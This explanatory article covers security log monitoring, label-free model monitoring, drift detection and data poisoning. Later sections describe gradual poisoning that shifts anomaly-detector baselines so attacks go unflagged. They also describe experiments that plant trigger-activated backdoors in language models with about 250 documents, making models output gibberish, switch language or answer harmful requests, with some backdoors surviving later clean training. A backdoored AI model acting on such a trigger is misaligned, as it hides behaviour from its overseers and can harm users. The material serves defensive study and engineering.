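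Checking that fields are filled cannot reveal this kind of loss, because the missing information has no field in the converted record. Engineers can find it by sending a test attack and comparing the raw log with the converted one, and they can limit the damage by keeping the raw log. CISA advises agencies not to keep the only lasting copy of an event in the SIEM, since processing on arrival can remove details that an investigator later needs.

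### Removing one layer of logs at a time

Canale tested how much detection depends on each kind of log by replaying the same simulated period without it. The simulation imitates systems Google has publicly described and contains both attacks and honest activity that resembles attacks. The main detector, graph fusion, combines weak signals about linked people, devices and services. Its recall was 0.78 with all the logs.

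| Layer removed | Share of all records | Recall afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime: what programs and networks do on production machines | 17% | 0.28 |
| Control plane: commands that start, stop and place programs | 12% | 0.64 |
| Employees' computers | 36% | 0.03 to 0.08 lower |
| Data storage | 12.5% | 0.03 to 0.08 lower |
| Identity: sign-ins and access decisions | 8% | 0.03 to 0.08 lower |
| Administration: code reviews, approvals and emergency access | 0.4% | 0.03 to 0.08 lower |
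| Observability: performance measurements and samples of requests | 14% | No measurable change |

A log's value has little to do with its size. Administrative logs produced about 1,460 records a day and logs from employees' computers roughly 150,000, yet losing either harmed detection about equally.

The smaller differences are uncertain. Canale's ten standard runs contain 359 attacks, or about 36 each. In a run of that size, a drop of 0.03 is about one attack, and the control plane's drop of 0.14 is about five attacks.

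The results also depend on which attacks Canale chose to simulate. Eight of the 26 types leave evidence only in the runtime logs, so removing those logs was bound to hurt detection. Removing the identity logs made little difference overall, but a company that worries mainly about account takeover still needs them. When a simulated account signed in from Zurich and then from São Paulo 40 minutes later, all the evidence was in the identity logs.

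Observability logs can also help detect attacks because they record how often each service calls each other service. In a separate test with many attacks in which a service made a call it had never made before, fusion found all 23 attacks with these counts and 18 without them.

Sign-in logs are also of limited use on their own. Canale ran the detectors on 58 days of sign-in records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, during which a team of testers acted as intruders. With false alarms limited to 100 a day, the detectors picked up the testers' activity in only one alert. The testers' sign-ins looked like the millions of legitimate sign-ins in which someone used a machine for the first time, and there were no other logs to compare them with.

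### Replaying known attacks every night

Canale also proposes a nightly test of the whole detection system. A program generates a new simulated period with known attacks and runs every detector on it. The test fails if recall is more than three standard deviations below the average of ten reference runs, or if false alarms are more than three standard deviations above the average of those runs.

Canale tried this on one fresh period, and every result was within its limits. Graph fusion's recall was 0.78, compared with an average of 0.76 and a standard deviation of about 0.04. This shows the test can pass a healthy system, but Canale did not run it on a deliberately broken one.

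The test seems like it could miss a serious fault. Three standard deviations below 0.76 is 0.64, the same recall that graph fusion had without the control plane. The system could lose that entire layer and still score right at the passing threshold. Replaying the same recorded attacks each night would make the test more sensitive, because recall would no longer vary with the random choice of attacks.

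A nightly replay must also pass through the real collectors and parsers to test them. Feeding simulated records straight to the detectors can reveal a bad change to a rule or model, but not a crashed forwarding program on the gateway. A good result is also weak evidence that the system will detect new attacks. After engineers had tuned the system's rules on 16 types of attack, graph fusion found 97 per cent of those but only 30 per cent of ten types that Canale added later.

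### Which logs are worth the cost

Collecting every log is expensive, and the American government has already moved away from a stricter 2021 rule that required federal agencies to keep a wide range of logs. Agencies struggled with storage costs and a growing number of separate tools, according to *From M-21-31 to M-26-14*, a blog post by Elastic, which sells log storage and search software.

In May 2026, the White House budget office (OMB) issued *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), which gave agencies more flexibility in logging. Each agency must now write a plan for meeting a minimum baseline and for any further logs it needs, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026). The baseline requires logs to remain searchable for six months and retrievable for a year, so logs older than six months can move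 to cheaper storage.

Many SOCs also collect logs that no detection rule uses. ITWeb's *Addressing the 57% blind spot* (2026) reports a Kaspersky survey in which rules covered an average of 43 per cent of the sources that SOCs collected, and about 30 per cent in the SOCs with the most data. Kaspersky, a security vendor, sells consulting services to fix this problem, and the figures come from organisations it assessed, so they may not be typical. Some of the unused logs serve other purposes, such as investigations or legal requirements.

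Deleting the unused logs would be a mistake, because one of them may hold the only evidence of an attack. Kaspersky found that databases were among the sources that rules most often failed to cover. In Canale's simulation, 39 attacks copied or moved unusually large amounts of data, and each left traces in only one log. No detector with a manageable number of false alarms found any of them. Canale then added baselines, for each hour of the day, of how much data each account normally reads from each table and how much normally moves between sites. With these, the system found 29 of the 39 attacks with no extra false alarms.

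Official rankings help a company decide where to start. The Australian Signals Directorate's list for office networks begins with critical systems likely to be targets, then internet-facing services such as remote access, and then the servers that manage identities. The gateway and the sign-in servers are therefore near the top, while employees' computers are tenth. The directorate's later list, *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion*, is ordered by type of log and begins with endpoint security tools, network devices and domain controllers (the servers that check sign-ins on many corporate networks). In the same guidance, the directorate discourages collecting logs for their own sake and asks organisations to check the health of priority sources regularly.

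The experiments broadly support giving high priority to process logs, which record what programs do on a machine. Holeman and colleagues found them the most valuable source and also the smallest, averaging 15 records per attack compared with 20 for web logs and 29 for network logs. In Canale's simulation, similar records made up much of the runtime layer, which mattered more than any other layer. Both studies concentrate on attacks against servers, so they are weaker evidence about stolen passwords.

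A summary can sometimes replace a much larger log. Counts of calls between services revealed all 23 unusual calls with 19,000 records a day, while detailed records of a random sample of requests revealed 19 and required 334,000 extra records a day. But CISA warns that summaries are often not enough for an analyst to reconstruct what happened. A company could send the counts to its SIEM and keep the detailed records in cheap storage.

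The checks need little computing power. In Canale's tests, even full attack detectors cost less than $0.0003 per million records, and counting records or comparing timestamps is simpler. Most of the work is writing test events and investigating alarms. The company can therefore check all 200 sources for silence and limit test events and hourly bands to the gateway, the sign-in servers and a few others. Someone should investigate within minutes if the gateway goes silent, but can leave a silent printer until the next working day.

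## Watching the model instead of the data

If a printer stops sending logs, the problem can wait until the next working day because those logs hardly affect what the model detects. Some engineers apply the same reasoning to all data. They monitor the model's predictions and accuracy, and check the inputs only when either changes.

One reason to watch the model instead of the data is that many data errors do little harm. If the device field in the sign-in feed is empty, the takeover model can still use the network address, the distance and the number of failed passwords, so most of its decisions will stay the same. Meta's engineers silenced their completeness alerts because so few concerned changes that mattered to a model. The model also makes its predictions after the data has passed through every server, parser and transformation program, so watching them can reveal a harmful fault anywhere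 in the pipeline, even one nobody thought to write a rule for.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

The case for watching the model instead of the data is strongest when the model has many features. Suppose a model uses 10,000 features, and a separate check on each one raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of days. That produces 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 false alarms a day, or 300 in a 30-day month. If one real fault also raises an alarm that month, only about one alarm in 300 is real. At ten minutes per alarm, engineers spend about 50 hours checking them all.

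For half the alarms to be true, each check could raise a false alarm only once in 300,000 days. If the metrics follow a normal distribution, the engineers would have to widen each band from 3.3 to about 4.65 standard deviations. They would then miss any fault that moves a feature by an amount between those two widths.

By contrast, a single band on the model's predictions, with the same error rate, raises one false alarm in 1,000 days. If it also catches one real fault a month, about 33 of every 34 alarms point to real faults.

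This argument is much weaker for a small feed. With 30 features, the separate checks raise about one false alarm a month, so if the feed also has one real fault a month, about half the alarms are real.

### What engineers monitor in practice

Many teams already monitor mainly predictions, according to *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, October 2025). The paper reports on seven focus groups with 37 data scientists, engineers and business staff from six organisations. In six sessions, prediction metrics were the main signal the machine-learning team actively monitored. Teams in five sessions tracked the features as the model received them, and teams in only two tracked the raw source tables.

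One engineer noticed that a model was making far fewer predictions than usual and traced the drop to a feature that had arrived empty from an upstream system. Broken data was the main kind of failure in six of the seven sessions, so the teams were largely using predictions to find faults in their data.

An alarm about predictions does not identify the fault. One team spent two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a configuration change where source data entered the system. Another discovered only after a few months that a filter had been removing a quarter of its data. The first team reported that it got fewer false alarms by combining monitoring of the data and the predictions. It acted only when several signals changed together, such as the share of empty values in a feature and the distribution of predictions.

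The researchers relied on what participants said they did and did not examine dashboards or incident records. They recruited participants through LinkedIn, online communities and their own contacts. The organisations were in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce, so a SOC may work differently. The popularity of prediction metrics doesn't show how many failures they miss.

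### Tracking predictions

A program tracks predictions by treating the model's output as another column of data and applying the same bands and distance measures it uses for features. For the takeover model, it could count the flagged sign-ins each day and compare the distribution of scores with that of a good month. This doesn't require labels (the correct answer for each record, here "honest" or "takeover"), so the program can raise an alarm on the day of the fault.

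The takeover model flags about 1,009 sign-ins on an average weekday. Suppose the standard deviation is 50. If the change from kilometres to miles makes the model flag only 700, the count is about six standard deviations low and raises an alarm. The crash of the remote-access gateway removes 4 per cent of the flagged sign-ins, which is about 40, or 0.8 standard deviations, so it goes unnoticed, as it did in the total number of records.

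A much worse failure would be even harder to notice. If the model stopped recognising takeovers altogether but kept flagging the same honest sign-ins, the number of flagged sign-ins would fall only from 1,009 to 1,000. Tracking predictions works for failures that affect many records, but takeovers are a tiny share of what this model flags.

### Comparing predictions with labels

Labels let engineers measure a model's errors directly. For rare events they need precision and recall rather than accuracy, because a model that never flagged anything would be 99.99 per cent accurate on the sign-in feed.

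Performance metrics also need enough examples. If there are ten takeovers a day, a model with a true recall of 90 per cent will catch seven or fewer on about 7 per cent of days by chance. Over a month with 200 takeovers, the standard deviation of the measured recall is about 2 percentage points, so a fall to 80 per cent would stand out.

By then the model has been failing for a month, and the labels may take even longer to arrive. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. A bank may confirm fraud only after an investigation or a customer's complaint, and loan defaults occur months after the lending decision. Naveed and colleagues explain that engineers measure drift instead of accuracy because labels are often unavailable.

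Acting on a prediction can also prevent the label from appearing. If the company blocks a flagged sign-in, it may never learn what the person would have done. Some teams in the focus groups kept a small control group in which they did not act on the model's predictions. Others could not because of regulation or the risk to the business. A SOC that kept such a group would have to let suspected intruders in.

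### Estimating accuracy without labels

Several methods try to estimate a model's accuracy from unlabelled data. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its chosen answer. Their method, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), has three steps:

1. Measure the model's error on labelled examples that it did not learn from. Suppose it gets 100 of 1,000 wrong, an error of 10 per cent.
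2. Sort these examples by confidence and find the threshold *t* that has 10 per cent of them below it. Suppose *t* is 0.72.
3. Count the new, unlabelled records with a confidence below *t*. If 180 of 1,000 fall below 0.72, the estimated error is 18 per cent, which means an accuracy of 82 per cent.

If *s*(*x*) is the model's confidence on record *x*, the method chooses *t* so that:

share of labelled examples with *s*(*x*) < *t* = share of labelled examples the model gets wrong

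The estimate is then:

estimated error = share of new records with *s*(*x*) < *t*

The 100 least confident answers are not necessarily the 100 wrong ones, because the model will be confident about some wrong answers and unsure about some right ones. The choice of *t* makes these two groups equal in size in the labelled data, and the estimate is good if they remain about equal in size in the new data.

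Garg and colleagues tested ATC on images and text. On new versions of ImageNet, a large photo collection, the best variant's estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6.2 for a method that measures how often two separately trained models disagree. The same variant did much worse on four collections whose new photos showed kinds of animals or objects missing from the training data, with average errors between 7 and 18 points. An attacker's new technique probably resembles this harder case.

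Even an error of 0.8 points is too large for the takeover model, because its accuracy would fall by only 0.009 points if it missed all ten of a day's takeovers instead of one.

Signals of this kind can also fail for language models. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that in 100-turn conversations with GPT-4o-mini, accuracy halved between turns 6 and 15, while a measure of consistency that requires no labels rose. Consistency eventually fell from 0.79 to 0.64, but long after most of the accuracy had gone. None of the candidate warning signals passed the paper's tests for early detection.

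### Why no estimate works for every shift

Suppose 100 of the company's daily sign-ins come from abroad, five of these are takeovers, and the model flags all 100. One day there are 200, and the model flags them all. The extra sign-ins might belong to staff at a conference, which would make five of the flags correct, or to intruders with stolen passwords, which would make 105 correct. If the records look the same in both cases, any method that uses only the records and the model's scores must give the same estimate of correct flags for both, so it is wrong in at least one.

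Garg and colleagues prove this in general. Suppose two different sets of probabilities for the true answers, A and B, both fit the old labelled data and the new unlabelled data. A model could answer "honest" on the records where "takeover" is more likely under A than under B, and "takeover" on the records where it is less likely. This model makes more errors if A is true than if B is true, but the available data is identical, so no method can estimate its accuracy correctly in both cases.

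A method can work only if it assumes enough about the change to leave one possible set of probabilities. Two assumptions are common:

- Under *covariate shift*, the mix of records changes, but a record with given features is as likely to be a takeover as before.
- Under *label shift*, takeovers become more or less common, but takeovers and honest sign-ins each look the same as before.

Under either assumption, engineers can calculate the new error by reweighting the old labelled examples. They take the average of *w* × *e*, where *e* is 1 if the model got the example wrong and 0 otherwise. Under covariate shift, the weight *w* is how common the example's features are now, divided by how common they were before. Under label shift, it is the same ratio for the example's label. Garg and colleagues show that the two calculations can give different errors for the same data. In the foreign sign-in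 example, covariate shift would imply ten takeovers among the 200, which is wrong in both the conference case and the intruder case.

The 2026 study by Leest and colleagues shows how much a wrong assumption can matter. Their model predicts which customers of a music-streaming service will cancel. In one scenario, customers listen less. In another, a program fails to match half the customers with their listening records and records their activity as zero. Average recorded activity falls in both scenarios, but customers become more likely to cancel only in the first.

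The researchers estimated the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, using reweighting and optimal transport. They compared both estimates with the assumption that the score had not changed. Reweighting assumes that the customers changed. Optimal transport assumes that only the recorded values changed, so it matches new records to old ones and keeps the old labels. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

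| What changed | Assume no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Matching of records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method helped only when its assumption was correct. When both changes happened together, doing nothing was better than either.

Leest and colleagues propose using the pipeline's records, such as whether each match succeeded, to find out what changed. A program then reproduces the changes in old labelled data and tests the model on the result. In experiments with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved the estimates. A good estimate of the model's accuracy may therefore depend on checks of the data, which is a problem for anyone who wants to monitor only the model.

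Some systems can work around missing labels because part of their input comes with a known answer. For example, a mobile-phone base station estimates how a radio signal changes on its way from a phone, and the phone sends pilot signals that the station already knows. In *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models*, Darabi, Jalali and colleagues (2026) hid some pilots from the model and compared its estimates with measurements of those pilots. In simulations, they used this error to switch between the model and an older method, which gave more accurate estimates than the model alone.

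But better estimates did not always improve reception. In one test with changing conditions, the switching system failed to receive 33 to 39 per cent of data blocks correctly, compared with 16 to 17 per cent for the older method alone. The sign-in company's test sign-ins similarly provide known answers, but the company would also have to check that success on them reflects success against real intruders.

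### Whether drift predicts lost accuracy

Experiments that measure both drift and accuracy show that many detectable changes are harmless. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) altered image collections, for example by adding noise to the images or rotating them, and checked whether statistical tests could detect the change. Tests on the image classifier's output probabilities worked best. With 1,000 images, they detected 70 per cent of the changes, compared with 54 per cent for tests on raw pixels.

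This supports watching the model, but the tests also detected changes that did no harm. In one experiment, a classifier learned to recognise 100 objects from photographs of one side and was then shown the other side. The tests found a clear difference between the two sets of photographs, but the classifier's accuracy did not suffer. Rabanser and colleagues even found a significant but harmless difference between the standard training and test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The difference arose because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right.

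Statistical significance shows only that a change is unlikely to be due to chance. With 100,000 sign-ins a day, a rise in the phone share from 30 to 30.6 per cent is four standard deviations, but it would hardly affect the takeover model.

Many evaluations of drift detectors never measure the effect on a model. Singh, for instance, gradually changed the ages in the income dataset and counted the days on which each detector raised an alarm. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test did so on up to 90 per cent of the days with drift, while another detector, maximum mean discrepancy, almost never did. These results show which detector is more sensitive, but not whether the alarms were needed.

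*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method meant to detect only harmful changes. D3M trains a model whose last layer can produce many slightly different versions of its predictions. On held-out data, it repeatedly finds the version that disagrees most with the model's main predictions and records how often the two differ. If disagreement on new data is higher than in, say, 90 per cent of these reference measurements, D3M raises an alarm. The idea is that the versions differ only where the training data does not settle the answer.

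The researchers trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict which patients would die within 14 days. Over the following years the data changed, but the model's performance fell little or not at all, and D3M raised few false alarms. In another test, they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added more and more patients from other age groups. Its performance clearly dropped, and D3M and all the other methods detected the change.

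D3M is less reliable on small batches. On three public datasets where a change was known to harm the model, it needed only 50 records to detect the problem in 69, 74 and 99 per cent of trials. A test on the model's outputs, similar to the one that worked best for Rabanser and colleagues, detected it in 46, 12 and 87 per cent. But D3M's 69 per cent, for heart disease, had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs, so a hospital could not rely on it with so few patients.

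Darabi and colleagues use a detector that raises an alarm when the error measured on the hidden pilots stays high, rather than when the inputs drift. It kept false alarms within the target in 113 of 135 simulated cases, and in 128 after the researchers adjusted how they set the threshold. The method works only where part of the input comes with a known answer, as the pilots do.

Together, the experiments show that input drift is weak evidence that a model is failing. They mostly involve images and hospital records, so the results may not apply to sign-ins. The results also have little bearing on declared rules, since a missing field is a fault even if the model's accuracy hasn't fallen yet.

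Engineers also can't tell from a drift alarm alone how to respond. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies, describes a website where visits from younger users suddenly drop. If an advertising campaign has briefly attracted older customers, the engineers can wait. A competitor's sale may require a new model, and a changed log format may require a repair. To tell these causes apart, the engineers need error logs and a calendar of the company's campaigns.

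### Security models and missing labels

Attackers change their methods to avoid detection, so security models tend to get worse with age. Published tests have often hidden this decline. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) found two common errors in tests of Android malware detectors, for which researchers had reported F1 scores of up to 0.99. Researchers had trained some detectors on apps newer than the ones used to test them, which is impossible in real use. Other tests contained an unrealistic share of malware.

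The F1 score depends heavily on the share of sign-ins that are takeovers. The takeover model catches 90 per cent of takeovers and raises false alarms on 1 per cent of honest sign-ins. Its F1 score is 0.94 on a test set where half the sign-ins are takeovers, but only 0.02 on the real feed, where one in 10,000 is a takeover.

Pendlebury and colleagues proposed rules for realistic tests and applied them to three detectors, using 129,000 apps spanning more than three years. The extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), reports that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time.

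Newer results on payment fraud support the same conclusion. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tests anomaly detectors on four successive periods. Their F1 scores fell by 24 to 30 per cent between the first period and the last. Retrained detectors scored 6.4 to 9.5 per cent higher than one that was never updated, but their scores also fell.

These detectors were weak from the start, and the F1 score of the one that was never updated fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Fraud also became rarer during the test, which lowers F1 even if a detector is as good as before. The biggest drop in scores came as the fraud rate fell from 3.49 to 3.13 per cent. A change of that size can lower F1 by at most about 11 per cent, so it probably explains only part of the decline.

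Researchers can measure this ageing because they have labels for every record, which a SOC lacks. Suppose the company learns of a takeover only when its model flags one. On an average day, the model catches nine of ten takeovers, and the company records nine. If intruders change their method and the model catches only four of ten, the company records four. Measured recall is 100 per cent on both days because the model caught every takeover on record, and attacks seem to have become rarer.

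Checks on the inputs are unlikely to reveal the new method either, because ten sign-ins are only 0.01 per cent of a day's records. An attacker can also poison the training data without reducing the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. Replaying attacks every night provides labels immediately, but only for attacks that somebody has already described.

Analysts could check a random sample of the sign-ins that the model did not flag. On an average day, one of these 98,991 sign-ins is a takeover, so a sample of 500 a day would include a takeover about once every 200 working days.

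Rabanser and colleagues suggest a more efficient way to choose which records to label. They train a second model to distinguish new data from old, and have a person label the new records that it most confidently identifies as new. If the original model gets many of these wrong, the change is probably harmful. In their experiments, this required 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than checking the whole sample. For the company, this method would direct analysts to the sign-ins least like those in the training data, but it would miss an intruder who imitates an employee's normal behaviour.

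## Telling an attack from ordinary change

Somebody who poisons training data can imitate ordinary records, just as an intruder who imitates an employee gets past a check for unusual sign-ins. Security engineers disagree about how much this matters. Those who trust monitoring argue that poisoned records have to differ from ordinary ones to change what the model learns, and that a good check will find the difference. Sceptics reply that an attacker can study the check before choosing the records, so monitoring catches accidents and careless attackers but misses careful ones.

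According to joint guidance from the NSA and its partner agencies, a slow change in the data or the model's accuracy is more likely to be drift, while an abrupt and dramatic change is more likely to be an attack on the model, because attackers often want a large effect quickly.

### Abrupt accidents

Many accidents are abrupt, such as the change from kilometres to miles and the crash of the remote-access gateway. The guidance counts a change of units as drift, although such a change would look like an attack under its own rule. It also says that a merger can create new patterns of data access that an AI system might mistake for a threat. Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack during its November 2025 outage, which was an accident.

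The rule also doesn't account for how rare attacks are. Suppose the company investigates 60 changes in a year, of which two are attacks, and half of the 58 innocent changes are abrupt. If both attacks are abrupt too, only two of the 31 abrupt changes (6 per cent) are attacks. If one attack is abrupt and the other gradual, one in 30 changes of each kind is an attack, so the rule doesn't help to identify attacks.

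### ANTIDOTE and the gradual attack

Attackers have a good reason to act gradually when a detector keeps learning. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) tested this on a detector that monitors a large network for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim's machines with traffic to overwhelm them.

The researchers used six months of traffic records from Abilene, a network that connected American universities. It had 12 main sites and therefore 144 routes, counting those from a site back to itself. The records contain 2,016 five-minute measurements a week. The detector receives only the total traffic on each link, which combines the traffic of many routes.

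The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the combinations of links whose traffic varies most. Four combinations account for most of the variation in Abilene. The detector splits each measurement *y* into a part that these four can explain and a remainder:

*y* = *y*(normal) + *y*(remainder)

The detector raises an alarm if the squared length of the remainder exceeds a threshold. Engineers retrain it every week on the previous week's traffic, leaving out anything it flagged.

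In the experiments, the attacker adds extra traffic to a route during training and floods the same route later. The extra traffic makes large swings on that route look normal, so less of the flood ends up in the remainder. The table gives the share of floods the detector missed. The last two rows come from Nelson's 2010 dissertation, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, which reports the same experiments in more detail.

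| Poisoning | Floods missed |
|---|---|
| None | 3.67% |
| 10% more traffic for one week, by an attacker who sees one link | 28% |
| 10% more traffic for one week, by an attacker who sees the whole network | 38% |
| Traffic growing by 5% a week for three weeks | 50% |
| Traffic growing by 15% a week for three weeks | over 70% |

To reach 50 per cent in a single week, the attacker had to add about 18 per cent more traffic. Three weeks of 5 per cent growth add about 16 per cent if the growth compounds, so going slowly saves little traffic overall, but no single week looks remarkable. When the growth was 5 per cent or less, the detector rejected only about 5 per cent of the added traffic each week. When the growth was 15 per cent, the detector rejected much more at first but learned to accept most of it within about a month.

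### A detector that extreme values cannot easily move

PCA is easy to poison because it measures variation by squaring, which gives extreme values a great deal of weight. Making it track more combinations of links does not help, as Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) had reported in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*. Their 2009 defence, also called ANTIDOTE, uses robust statistics, which are measures that a minority of extreme values can hardly change. It replaces the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD):

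MAD = 1.486 × median of |*r*ᵢ − median(*r*)|

The factor 1.486 makes the MAD match the standard deviation when the data is normally distributed. For example, five weekday sign-in counts, in thousands, might be 96, 98, 100, 102 and 104. The median is 100 and the distances from it are 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4. The median distance is 2, so the MAD is 1.486 × 2, or about 3.0. The standard deviation is 3.2. If an attacker changes the 104 to 204, the standard deviation rises to 47 but the MAD stays at 3.0. A public holiday with only 30,000 sign-ins would also hardly widen a band built on the MAD.

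ANTIDOTE looks for the combinations of links with the largest median absolute deviation (MAD) and also uses medians to set its alarm threshold. Nelson reports that, for any amount of added traffic, attackers evaded ANTIDOTE about half as often as the original detector. On clean data, it performed almost as well as the original. When the poisoning grew by 2 per cent a week, ANTIDOTE still missed fewer than 20 per cent of floods after ten weeks, while the original missed more than half. Faster growth worked for a few weeks but then became less effective, because ANTIDOTE rejected more and more of the added traffic.

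These results probably overstate how well the defence works. The researchers designed their best-informed attack to fool the original detector, and it was the weakest of the three against ANTIDOTE. An attack designed to fool ANTIDOTE might do better, and Nelson leaves the worst case as an open question.

The multi-week tests also used simulated traffic with the same pattern every week. Real Abilene traffic changed so much over the six months that the original detector often performed badly even without poisoning. Rubinstein and colleagues explain that a detector cannot tell harmless drift from poisoning when traffic changes this much. The guidance's rule is therefore least useful for feeds that drift a lot, where engineers would most want it.

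### How honest records limit a gradual attack

Gradual poisoning has limits when honest records keep arriving. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derives these limits for detectors that flag anything too far from the average of past data. The limits depend on how much of the traffic the attacker controls and how many false alarms the detector is allowed to raise.

A simple case shows why. Suppose a detector flags any sign-in more than two hours from the account's average sign-in time, and the employee always signs in at nine. An intruder with the password always signs in as late as the detector allows. If *r* is the permitted distance and *ν* is the intruder's share of the sign-ins, the average stops moving when it has shifted by:

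*d* = *ν* × *r* / (1 − *ν*)

With a fifth of the sign-ins, the intruder can shift the average by at most 0.2 × 2 / 0.8 = 0.5 hours. The average settles at 9:30, so the detector never accepts a sign-in later than 11:30, however long the intruder keeps trying.

An intruder who makes half of the sign-ins can move the average to eleven o'clock. If the average moves any later, the employee's own nine o'clock sign-ins set off alarms. Those alarms would be a useful clue, but if the program leaves flagged records out of the baseline, as the Abilene detector did, the employee's sign-ins no longer keep the average from moving later, and the intruder can move it anywhere. A person should therefore review the records that a learning detector rejects, particularly when it starts to reject records from a source that has always been reliable.

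### Why totals and averages miss small poisoned sets

An attacker may not need to move a baseline at all. If the false records are few enough, no batch metric will notice them:

shift in the average = share of false records × (their average − the usual average)

Suppose an attacker gets 50 false sign-ins into each day's 100,000, each at a distance of 500 kilometres. They raise the mean distance from its normal 20 kilometres by 0.0005 × 480 = 0.24 kilometres. That is about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the mean stays within the band of three standard deviations.

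Comparing whole distributions can also miss a small attack. If a share *ε* of a batch is false and the rest is normal, the false records can raise the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic by at most *ε*, whatever they contain. In this case the limit is 0.0005. With 100,000 records, chance alone pushes the statistic above 0.0043 on about one day in 20, so the test cannot reliably distinguish poison that makes up less than 0.4 per cent of the feed from chance variation.

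The same 50 records each weekday can greatly affect a model, even if they are a tiny share of the whole feed, because the model has few examples from which to learn a rare pattern. Over a month of 20 weekdays, they add up to 1,000 examples labelled honest, while the month has only 200 real takeovers. If all 1,000 resemble one kind of takeover, the model may learn that this kind is harmless.

### The 250-document study

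*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on this point. It found that whether an attacker could poison a language model depended on the number of poisoned documents in the training text, and hardly at all on the percentage. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the text, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more of it.

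The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text in each of these eight set-ups and ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

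The poison was meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Here the model was supposed to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The researchers scored how much less predictable the text became after the trigger, where an increase of 50 already meant visible damage. The increase was over 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

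For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016 per cent. If all documents were about the same length, someone who read 1,000 at random would have a 0.16 per cent chance of seeing a poisoned one.

Smaller experiments gave similar results. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, fine-tuning existing chat models (training them further on a small dataset) made them answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The models behaved normally without the trigger, so ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

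In the joint guidance, the NSA suggests adding clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples until the model forgets them, but in these experiments, mixing in more clean data hardly helped. Training on clean data alone after the poisoning did weaken the language-switching backdoor, though slowly and by an amount that varied between runs. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) is more favourable to the advice. It reports that mixing in clean data can weaken its attack, provided the defender has enough data known to be clean.

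The figure of 250 documents may not hold for other attacks or larger models. The researchers tested simple backdoors, and a more complicated behaviour might require more documents. Their largest model was small by current standards. They also did not test whether the main backdoor survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, or whether the documents would get through the filters developers apply to web text. Documents full of gibberish seem fairly easy to filter out, though documents written for another kind of attack could read like normal prose.

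*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text. The backdoors survived three later stages of clean training, which taught the models to operate a computer by typed commands. However, the paper sets the amount of poison as a rate rather than a number of documents, so it does not show that a backdoor from 250 documents would survive this training.

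*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measures whether text planted on web pages remains after crawling, text extraction and quality filtering. The paper notes that Wikipedia, the subject of earlier work on poisoning, supplies only 0.067 per cent of the documents in a modern training collection, so most of the opportunity for poisoning is on other sites.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies how the effect of poisoning changes with scale and derives growth rates that differ by regime. Its experiments control the share of poisoned tokens and also measure damage on clean text, which is a different attack goal from planting a hidden backdoor. The number of poisoned documents needed may therefore stay constant with scale for some attacks but not others.

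### Removing outlying records before training

If a few false records don't show up in totals, a program can examine each record and remove the strangest before training. The NSA recommends this before every training run. A simple filter averages the honest sign-ins and the takeovers separately, measures how far each record is from the average for its label, and drops the furthest 5 per cent.

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, showed how to calculate the most damage that poison can do after such a filter. Training chooses the model with the lowest loss, a number that measures how badly a model fits its examples. Take any candidate model *θ*. Training on the clean and false records together must find a model that fits them at least as well as *θ* does, so:

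loss on clean data ≤ *L*(*θ*) + *ε* × *M*(*θ*)

The poisoned model's average loss on clean data is at most *L*(*θ*) + *εM*(*θ*), where *L*(*θ*) is the average loss of a candidate model *θ* on clean data, *ε* is the number of false records divided by the number of clean ones, and *M*(*θ*) is the candidate's largest possible loss on any record that passes the filter. If *L* is 0.10, *ε* is 3 per cent and *M* is 2, the limit is 0.10 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.16. This limit holds for every possible set of false records. Engineers can try many candidates and use the one that gives the lowest limit.

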